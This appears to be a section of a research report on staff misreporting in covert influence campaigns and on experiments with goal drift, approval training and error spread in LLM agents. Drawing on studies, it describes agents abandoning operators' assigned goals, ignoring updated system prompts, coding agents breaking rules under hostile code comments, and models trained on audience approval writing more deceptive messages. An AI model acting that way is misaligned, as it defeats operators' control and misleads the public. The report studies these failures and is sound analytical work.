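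Rid (2024), a political scientist who examined the files for *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, found that the firm also showed its funders Western exposés of its campaigns as proof of the campaigns' impact. The files are good evidence of what the firm claimed but poor evidence of what it achieved, because it wrote many of them to win or keep funding and counted even exposure as success.

OpenAI sometimes sees such reports because staff use its chatbot, ChatGPT, to write them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network, probably from China, that generated social media comments and drafted a performance review. The review covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, and it closely matched what OpenAI's investigators saw the network do. But the network had generated 220 comments for a smear video about the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and the video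 displayed only 199, so most of its apparent audience was probably the network itself. Even an accurate review of the staff's work could therefore leave their superiors with no idea whether anyone had listened.

Two later OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), allow more comparisons of this kind. In all of these operations, people decided what to post and used ChatGPT as a tool.

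| Operation | What staff reported or had to produce | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police unit's "cyber special operations" | Over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments, by the unit's own count |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | 20 posts per account per day, plus daily progress updates | Usually fewer than ten reactions to a Facebook post |
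| Comments in support of President Marcos, linked to a Philippine marketing company | Sales pitches and statistics for clients | Fewer than ten replies, likes or shares for every comment OpenAI found |
| Comments against American data centres, probably by a contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Work reports on building an audience and keeping accounts active | Little sign of a genuine audience |

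The police unit's figures mean that fewer than 0.3 per cent of its posts met the threshold of 300 shares or comments. That threshold is high, so many of the others may have had some readers. However, when OpenAI searched for one of the campaigns that the unit described, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, most of the posts it found had no engagement. The unit gave the low figure in its own reports and admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days, so staff do not always exaggerate, even when they have a reason to.

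Post counts are misleading partly because a supervisor with a quota would count every post equally, although the size of an audience depends on much more than the number of posts. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single batch that a Russian user had generated with one prompt. The most successful got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful got 57 views, and the account that posted it had 827 followers.

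Quotas can also favour methods that reach fewer people. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The Argentine operation had only a few hundred followers on each of its Facebook pages, but regional news sites published some of its articles. An employee who must post 20 times a day from every account has little time to write something an editor would accept.

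The clearest case of false reporting is a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that the operation's staff used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian outlet did report such an event, and a member of the European Parliament responded to Polish coverage of it. In other reports, the staff took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI concluded that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

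Outsiders cannot always tell which claims are false. The staff claimed credit for a fabricated story about the Argentine president buying luxury collars for his dogs. Investigators had earlier linked the story to a Russian network called Politology. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both, so the staff's claim may have been true or false.

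The same operation also ran a research centre that publicly studied relations between India and Latin America. The local researchers it hired apparently did not know that they worked for Russians, so they could not have deliberately pursued the operation's goal. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was their own original research. This work made the centre look respectable, but a covert operator cannot give such people a statement of intent and expect them to act on it.

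OpenAI sees what people type into ChatGPT and what remains online, but not the posts that platforms have already deleted or the work that an operation's staff do with other tools. It learns about internal reports only when staff use ChatGPT to write them. Public engagement figures also miss some of the harm. The Chinese police unit claimed to have driven dissidents to post less or give up, and OpenAI warns against dismissing such claims just because the unit's posts had few readers. OpenAI is also not neutral about every campaign it describes. The operations in its June 2026 report campaigned against the building of AI data centres and, in one case, probably against OpenAI itself.

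### When software replaces the staff

A language model does not volunteer, so the selection that shaped Obama's workforce largely disappears. The model may still misjudge what people care about. The health agency can test for this before launch by comparing the model's predictions of people's main worries about the vaccine in each region with a survey. It can also instruct the agents to ask people what worries them before offering any arguments. The remaining risk is that the few people who write the instructions probably care far more about vaccination than the public does, and their assumptions will reach every conversation.

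Drift caused by reporting targets is more likely to recur, because people will still run the fleet and report to someone, and software makes the usual figures even less informative. Savchuk's 200 comments at least showed that someone had worked a shift, whereas the agency's agents can produce 200,000 messages a day whether or not the messages help anyone. If agents can reply to one another, they can also generate engagement without any people. Agents can also start to pursue the score itself, either through the notes they keep or because developers trained the model on audience approval.

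The agency should therefore rely on figures that don't come from the agents or the staff who run them. It could phone a random sample of people a week after their conversations and ask whether they know where to get the vaccine and what side effects to expect. Vaccination records are closer to the final goal but risky as a target, because an agent that pushes appointments would count as a success. The agency would still need someone to read the conversations, as the reviewer of Secured Borders did.

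## Experiments on goal drift in single agents

Researchers can run a software agent many times, change one thing, and record whether it still pursues its goal. They could not do this with campaign volunteers, because a party cannot rerun an election campaign with the same people and different instructions.

An agent's goal can drift while its instructions stay the same, because other text influences it too. After a month, one of the health agency's agents may be reading fifty pages of notes, questions and its own earlier replies along with a one-page system prompt. Repeated requests for appointments can pull it away from its goal and toward offering them, and so can earlier replies in which it already offered them. If the instructions don't cover appointments, the agent has to guess what to do. The goal can also be off from the start if a developer trained the model on a substitute for it,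 such as audience approval.

### The stock-trading test

Arike and colleagues made each agent the portfolio manager of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent received new share prices and a budget, then bought and sold stocks. No stock served both goals, so the researchers could tell which goal the agent was pursuing from its purchases rather than its own statements.

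The pressure came from messages inside the simulation. News articles described more successful rivals, investors and employees complained about the fund's direction, and other messages contained distracting technical questions. Once an agent began to drift, it received articles praising the new strategy. No message contained an order to change its goal. The researchers found that blunt demands worked less well than appeals to the helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty that developers train into models, such as an email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds.

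Four models each traded for 30 quarters, with 20 runs per condition. The drift score measured how much smaller a share of the budget went to the assigned goal than in an undisturbed run. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Nearly all the drift disappeared when a few extra sentences told the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

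The comparison with undisturbed runs shows that the competing messages were a cause of the drift. It does not explain why agents gave up the profit goal more readily than the emissions goal. The models may have preferred the emissions goal, or the environmental messages may have been more convincing.

The stronger models drifted more with the plain prompt and the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The stronger models also benefited more from the explicit prompt. Perhaps they respond more strongly to all their input, whether it is an instruction or an email.

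In a harder version, the agent first had to seek profit as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund met a set target. Explicit instructions were no longer enough to prevent drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of profit-seeking. Agents failed more often through inaction, by keeping high-emission stocks that they should have sold.

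### Copying earlier behaviour

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for this failure. One was that the system prompt has less effect as more text separates it from the agent's next action. To test this, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or part of a word). Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone does not explain the drift.

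Another possible explanation was pattern-matching, in which the agent continues whatever pattern its earlier replies set. To test this, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with a meaningless sentence. Agents did worse the more of these replacements they had in their history, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most. However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies the meaningless sentence also cannot trade, which gives it the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that agents copy their earlier replies, but it doesn't show that they pick up a goal from them.

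The researchers also swapped histories between models to test whether better reasoning about the goal helps an agent keep to it. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit-seeking phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and Sonnet made its first wrong purchases when it continued one that GPT-4o mini had begun. Again, most of the individual differences were not significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* took up the idea of swapped histories in March 2026, using newer models in the same simulation. It scores drift in each quarter as

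*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget.

If an agent puts 70 per cent of its budget into stocks that fit its goal and 30 per cent into stocks that do not, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. If it leaves the 30 per cent unspent instead, the score is 0.15, so unspent money counts half as much as misspent money. The score can return to zero when an agent corrects itself, whereas the earlier score added up the whole run, so a bad start still counted after the agent had corrected it.

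Under the original pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. In the next experiment, GPT-4o mini traded and drifted for 30 quarters before a newer model took over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, resisted better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered completely. When the inherited history included 32 quarters spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters, making it the only model that resisted throughout.

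The contrast between a model's own history and an inherited one is strong evidence that the history matters. But in the test under pressure, all the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run and inherited its portfolio along with its messages. After the temporary goal ended, most models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, so part of what looks like inherited drift is a failure to sell those stocks.

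Cleaning up matters in persuasion too, because replacing an agent with a better one does not correct what the old one has already told people. The health agency could also carry drift over by accident if it let a better model read the old agents' notes.

Developers have since replaced most of these models. The late 2026 studies below cover memory, supervision and conversation, so they do not settle whether current models would inherit drift in the same way.

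### Changed and ambiguous instructions

An operator may also want an agent to change its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested this by letting models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewriting the system prompt to call for lower emissions without announcing the change in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. So even if the health agency updates every system prompt at once, agents with long histories may not act on the change. Announcing it in the conversation or clearing the agents' memories might help, though the experiment tested neither.

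*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls state drift. The agent has the current fact or rule in its context but acts on an older version. If pharmacies now reserve the vaccine for people over 65, an agent might have that rule in its context and still send a 40-year-old to a pharmacy. Better search would not help, because the agent has already found the rule. It is hard to know how common this failure is, because the study relies on judge models to identify it, and a judge from a different model family agreed with the main one only modestly (kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

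Ambiguity is easier to isolate, because researchers can change one requirement and leave the rest of the prompt alone. *Inherited Goal Drift* compared prompts that did and did not tell the agent to use its whole budget, including the money tied up in stocks it already held. GPT-5 mini recovered fully from the inherited history when the prompt stated this requirement and struggled when it did not. The other models did about equally well or slightly better with the clearer prompt, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did marginally worse. Ambiguity therefore explains much of GPT-5 mini's drift but little of the other models' drift. It is also debatable whether an agent that misses an unstated requirement has drifted, since it may have followed the instructions as written.

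An operator also cannot predict drift just by testing whether an agent follows the system prompt over a conflicting user message. In one test, the goal was profit in the system prompt and lower emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed.

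### Drift toward the model's own tendencies

An assigned goal may conflict with preferences a model acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments arguing against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the two values were swapped.

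Each condition had a version without hostile comments, so the design isolates their effect. It isolates the effect of the model's values less clearly, because the comments in favour of security may have been better arguments. The most useful result for an operator is that GPT-5 mini recovered very well in the trading test but gave way completely here, so an agent's resistance in one task is weak evidence of its resistance in another.

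Simulated political debates test drift in a setting closer to persuasion. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) set up discussions among a simulated Republican, a simulated Democrat and a default agent with no assigned party. The partisans gradually moved toward the default agent's position, and they drifted toward the model's usual view even when the default agent was absent. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican agent shifted toward neutral while the Democratic and neutral agents stayed roughly where they were. If a party ran its campaign with such agents, they could all drift in the same direction, producing a shared bias that grows over time.

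Some goals fit a model badly, so it argues for them weakly from the start, which is different from drifting away from them later. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice assistant argued either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far. For the first position, it combined evidence with answers to the listener's reasons. For the second, it relied less on evidence, hedged more and changed the subject more often.

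### Long conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers put a test question to one copy and used a program to measure how well the answer followed that copy's prompt. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its prompt within eight rounds and began to follow its partner's instruction. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, later found that agents in some settings abandoned their roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70 per cent of conversations.

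Li and colleagues suspect that attention decay causes drift. When a model produces a word, it gives different weights to different parts of the preceding text, and the weight on the system prompt fell as the conversation went on. It dropped from one turn to the next but stayed almost constant while the chatbot was writing. Attention decay could therefore still be a cause even though Arike and colleagues found that length alone causes little drift, because their filler was a single message, which tested the effect of more text but not of more turns. However, Li and colleagues showed only that attention decay accompanies drift.

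*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Each model played characters such as HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As the dialogues went on, the models behaved more as they do without an assigned character, especially when users asked for practical help instead of chatting about the character. Every dialogue fit well within the model's context window, so the models still had room for their instructions.

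A fleet could lose reach this way without giving up its goal. Suppose the health agency gives its agents ten different voices for ten audiences. If the agents all revert to the model's default voice, their messages become more alike, and some audiences may stop listening. A check on whether the agents still support vaccination would not detect this, and their messages might even appear more coherent.

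A model's default character is not always stable either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity and found that they moved only slightly away from the usual assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, but much further when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. An agent may therefore drift more when talking with parents who are frightened about a child's reaction to a vaccine than with people who ask about opening hours.

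People can also persuade the agent that is supposed to persuade them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), both people and models changed their positions during long discussions, though both had mostly settled by the 21st turn. When people reasoned step by step, they changed the model's response 41 per cent of the time. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model, and its choices in related tasks changed in 40.6 per cent of cases. But these were the model's own views, and an agent might hold more firmly to an explicit goal.

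An agent that accepts a correct objection to its advice is doing what the health agency wants, so a change of position is not always a fault. Most of these experiments also measured shifts only within one conversation. They show how drift could begin, but it might not carry over to the next person the agent talks to unless the agent saved it in its notes.

### Training on approval

An operator may also retrain the model on whatever messages its audience likes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. A larger model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between them.

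El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the readers thought of each version. The table gives the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the simulated readers liked the trained and untrained models equally. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

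| Task and model | Win rate of trained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest rise, in Qwen's social media posts, came with the largest gain in approval. At those rates, a fleet that sends 200,000 messages a day would send about 9,600 deceptive ones, up from about 3,300. The other rises were much smaller in absolute terms. Llama's social media posts, the one exception, became more accurate but encouraged unsafe behaviour more often (1.37 per cent of posts, up from 0.98).

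Some of the paper's headline figures exaggerate how closely approval and deception are linked. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. Its election figures also combine results from different models. With the simpler method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent while their win rate was only 50.1 per cent, so deception can evidently increase with almost no gain in approval.

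The simulated readers saw the messages but not the facts behind them, so they could penalise a false claim only if it sounded implausible. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This confirms the gain in approval for one model and task, but does not show whether people would have noticed the false claims.

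Comparing the models before and after training shows that the training changed them. To show that approval caused the change, researchers would also need to train a model on randomly chosen versions, since any further training might weaken its habit of sticking to the facts.

This cause is also harder for an operator to detect. If the health agency retrains its model on replies that people rated highly, every fresh copy will carry the change, so the agency would have to keep the earlier version for comparison. The agency could also reward only replies that a nurse has checked for accuracy, though this would be slower and more expensive.

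### From trading to persuasion

Trading tests can show that a factor can produce drift, but they are a poor guide to how often it would in a persuasive agent, because results vary widely even between simulations. *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated its tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while staff urged it to treat the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting agent under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

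In the trading test, each purchase served one goal or the other, but a single reply about a vaccine can both inform and pressure someone. Telling a trading agent to ignore everything except profit nearly eliminated drift under pressure, but a persuasive agent that ignored everything except its goal could not answer objections or adapt to different audiences. The health agency could therefore be this strict only about facts and prohibitions.

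There is some direct evidence that persuasive agents give up their assigned positions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had to argue for assigned answers, many of them false, to reasoning questions. The final experiment left out six of the 30 questions because the model had conceded most often on them. The conversations lasted at most five minutes, so a persuasive agent can abandon its position long before its context fills up. But a false answer is harder to defend than sound health advice.

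Most conversations with the public will be short, whereas the dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. For the agency, the greater danger is probably what agents carry from one conversation to the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that compressing an agent's context to save space can silently erase parts of it. The lost parts might include a prohibition.

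Drift is also hard to catch as it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it builds up from actions that each look plausible, and proposes training a separate agent to detect and correct it while the work is under way. For example, offering one person an appointment may be sensible, and the problem appears only when the agent offers one to everybody.

Averages can hide the worst cases of drift. *The Horizon Gap* reports that in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered. If one in 500 of the health agency's agents broke down in this way, ten agents would be giving bad advice. Even if those ten had a drift score of 1 and the rest had 0, the fleet's average would be only 0.002.

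## Experiments on coordination and error in groups of agents

An agent that works alone and gives bad advice misleads only the people it talks to. If other agents read its replies or notes, they may repeat the advice, and an agent that finds the same claim in five places may treat it as confirmed. But these agents can also catch each other's mistakes. Whether they catch more errors than they spread depends on who reads whom, which model they run on, and whether they can check a claim against anything outside the group.

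### One false claim in four structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to organise a group of agents. Independent agents never communicate, and a program simply joins their outputs together. In a centralised group, an orchestrator divides the work, checks the results and combines them. In a decentralised group, all the agents exchange messages directly and debate until they agree. A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but its agents also exchange some messages directly.

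Suppose one of the health agency's 5,000 agents talks to a confident caller and then wrongly records that people with asthma cannot have the vaccine. About 2 per cent of the questions the fleet receives are about asthma.

If the agents are independent, the one making the false claim misinforms about 0.8 people a day across its 40 conversations. The other agents neither adopt the claim nor correct it. Staff who read 1,000 of the fleet's 200,000 daily replies would see it about once every 250 days.

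In a centralised fleet, the agent passes the claim to the orchestrator in its daily report. If the orchestrator compares the claim with the official guidance, it can reject the claim and correct the agent's notes. Otherwise, it may add the claim to every agent's instructions, and 4,000 people a day would then hear it.

In a decentralised fleet, the outcome depends on how fast agents adopt the claim and how fast they drop it. Suppose each agent that holds the claim tells one other agent every hour, and half the listeners that do not hold it adopt it, including those that dropped it earlier. Suppose a tenth of the holders drop it each hour after rereading the guidance. More than 1,000 agents will hold the claim within a day, and the number will level off at about 4,000. If holders drop the claim faster than they pass it on, it dies out.

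In a hybrid fleet, the claim may spread among the agents before it reaches the orchestrator in dozens of reports. If the orchestrator treats these as separate observations, it will be more confident in the claim than if a single agent had reported it, even though all the reports trace back to one phone call.

### When more agents help

Kim and colleagues gave every group the same prompts, tools and total amount of computing, and varied only the structure and the model. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Because the total was fixed, each agent in a group had less computing than an agent working alone.

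The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a lone agent solved 34.9 per cent of the tasks and a group with an orchestrator solved 63.1 per cent, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a lone agent solved 56.8 per cent, a group with an orchestrator 28.2 per cent, and independent agents 17.0 per cent. To build a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The group had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third build the wall. Averaged over all tasks and structures, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than a lone agent.

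The best-supported finding is that groups of agents seldom help when a single agent can already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. In Siebielec and Raciborski's test, consumer chatbots answered 86 to 98 per cent of vaccination questions correctly, so having several agents debate every reply would probably waste money. The agency would gain more from using a group for work that splits into parts, such as identifying the rumours circulating in each of ten regions.

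The table gives averages over all six sets of tasks. The last column is each structure's share of failed tasks divided by the lone agent's share.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Extra reasoning turns | Error amplification | Failures relative to a lone agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
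| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from records of the agents' work, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed only 18 per cent more tasks than a lone agent, and the other structures failed about as many as a lone agent did. (Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, presumably because they average differently.) In their statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on performance. This is weak evidence against an effect, because they used one value per structure for all tasks, which makes it hard to separate amplification from the other differences between the structures.

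The independent groups also had an unusually weak design, because the program that joined their outputs did not compare them. If five agents each independently have a 20 per cent chance of error, a majority vote is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. Agents that share a model would gain less from voting, because their errors are correlated.

The types of error tell an operator who cares about coherence more. Independent agents left out something they had already established in 24.1 per cent of cases and contradicted themselves in 16.8 per cent. The figures were 11.2 and 11.5 per cent for agents that debated, and 8.3 and 9.1 per cent for agents with an orchestrator. Hybrid groups, which combined an orchestrator with direct exchange between agents, failed to coordinate in 12.4 per cent of cases, against 1.8 per cent with an orchestrator alone, so the direct exchange mostly added confusion.

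The number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a group more than tripled its turns. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents, and one of the two models they used for this test did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents doing web development used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. Both results are about agents that work together on one task, so they are evidence against putting 5,000 agents in one discussion, but not against running 5,000 agents that each talk to different people.

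### Why groups fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents. Six experts studied records of the agents' work on more than 200 tasks, and the final version of the study covers 1,642 such records. It sorts the failures into 14 types in three categories:

- **System design.** Agents depart from the task they were given, repeat steps they have finished, lose track of the conversation, or do not recognise when to stop. This is the largest category.
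- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent withholds something another agent needs, ignores what another agent told it, or guesses when it should have asked. These make up about a third of the failures.
- **Verification.** The group stops too early, or checks its work incompletely or wrongly.

Verifiers often checked only superficial features. One group wrote a chess program that passed the check because it compiled, even though it did not follow the rules of chess. A checking agent in the health agency's fleet could make a similar mistake by approving replies that are polite and have references, without opening the references.

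Cemri and colleagues also redesigned some of the groups without changing the underlying model, and success rose by 9.4 per cent in one test and 15.6 per cent in another. So at least some of these failures come from how developers organise the agents, and a better model might not remove them.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three such failures in groups estimating probabilities. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, a group trying to reach consensus settled near the midpoint. These are single cases, so they don't establish how often such failures happen.

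### Copied errors and conformity

An agent can mention a false claim without believing it, for example to correct it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) therefore counts a claim as adopted only when an agent commits to it or uses it as a premise. An agency that only searched its logs for "asthma" and "cannot have the vaccine" would also count agents that were refuting the rumour. The paper defines false consensus as a state in which the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

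*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains how a group reaches false consensus. When an agent makes an unsupported claim, other agents receive it in their contexts, treat it as evidence, and repeat it in their own messages. Each repetition makes the claim look better supported, although no agent has found new evidence.

Giving every agent the correct guidance may not be enough to prevent this. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies a single handoff between two agents and finds that errors persist even when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them. The agency may therefore need to tell its agents that the official guidance overrides anything another agent reports.

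In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a group of agents had to reconstruct an event from its members' testimony, and one member lied. Of the agents that had only the true account after the first round, 82.87 per cent had also picked up the false one by the second. Of those that had only the false account, 38.31 per cent had also picked up the true one. The false account also passed through longer chains of agents. However, the false account came from the agent in the key role and the true one from an agent in a secondary role, so the others may have deferred to the more important witness. If so, a false claim from the agency's orchestrator would be more dangerous than the same claim from an ordinary agent.

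Agents also give up correct beliefs when a group contradicts them. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 17.63 per cent of factual questions wrong without social influence and 41.59 per cent wrong in one condition with it. Some models corrected themselves afterwards, but others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept believing the false memory. An agent that kept the false belief would still give the wrong answer after the agents that misled it had been corrected. This would be goal drift if the answer departed from the agent's brief.

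*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes false consensus caused by shared bias from false consensus caused by conformity, in which each agent moves toward what the others seem to think. If agents write down their answers before they read one another's, any agreement at that point is not due to conformity. Writing answers down first would also reduce conformity itself, but not shared bias. A language model that checks the agents' work can conform too.

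The evidence so far for using several models to counter shared bias is discouraging. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on web-browsing tasks. Mixed groups with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below groups of only the stronger model, and decentralised mixed groups scored 2 points above. Most of that gain came from the stronger model in the mix. However, the test does not isolate the effect of diversity, because many mixed groups combined strong models with weak ones.

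### Loss of detail in relays

Information often passes through several agents before it reaches one that can use it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models this as a chain in which each step transmits a signal with reliability γ. If the signal starts with strength μ, it has strength

γ^*L* μ

after *L* steps. With γ = 0.95, six steps reduce it to 74 per cent of its original strength. A chain like this can only lose information, so a relay is worthwhile only if agents along the way add something new, such as the result of a search.

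Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how many facts real models lose when they pass a message from one agent to the next. Each test began with a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Six agents rewrote the brief in turn, each working from the previous version. A strong commercial model retained an average of at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in each of five formats. When instructed to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, it retained all the facts. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters retained only 61 to 82 per cent.

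Zeng also inserted a wrong name halfway through the small model's chains. Three steps later, the name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the format. It did not noticeably damage the other facts. No agent could have known the name was wrong, because nothing else in the message contradicted it. A reliable relay therefore preserves errors as faithfully as facts, and the agents need an outside source to correct them.

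An earlier study cited by Zeng found that accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages. Zeng suggests that accuracy falls this far only if the model is weak or the stages transform the content instead of copying it. An orchestrator that condenses 200,000 conversations into one report is transforming them. The agency can therefore expect a new dosage rule to reach its agents intact, but it should be less confident that a report of an unusual side effect will reach its staff.

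Tone changes along a chain too. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, with six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, values toward which texts move wherever they start. If *x* is a text's initial score, they fitted its final score as

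*y* = *I* + *sx*.

When *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to an attractor at *I*/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* measures how strongly texts move toward it. If positivity runs from −1 to 1, *I* is 0.45 and *s* is 0.25, the attractor is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.65, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.4 to 0.35.

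Attraction was weakest when agents had to rephrase a text and strongest when they had to continue it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell almost to zero. If the agency's agents build on one another's messages, the ten voices they use for ten audiences may therefore converge after enough steps.

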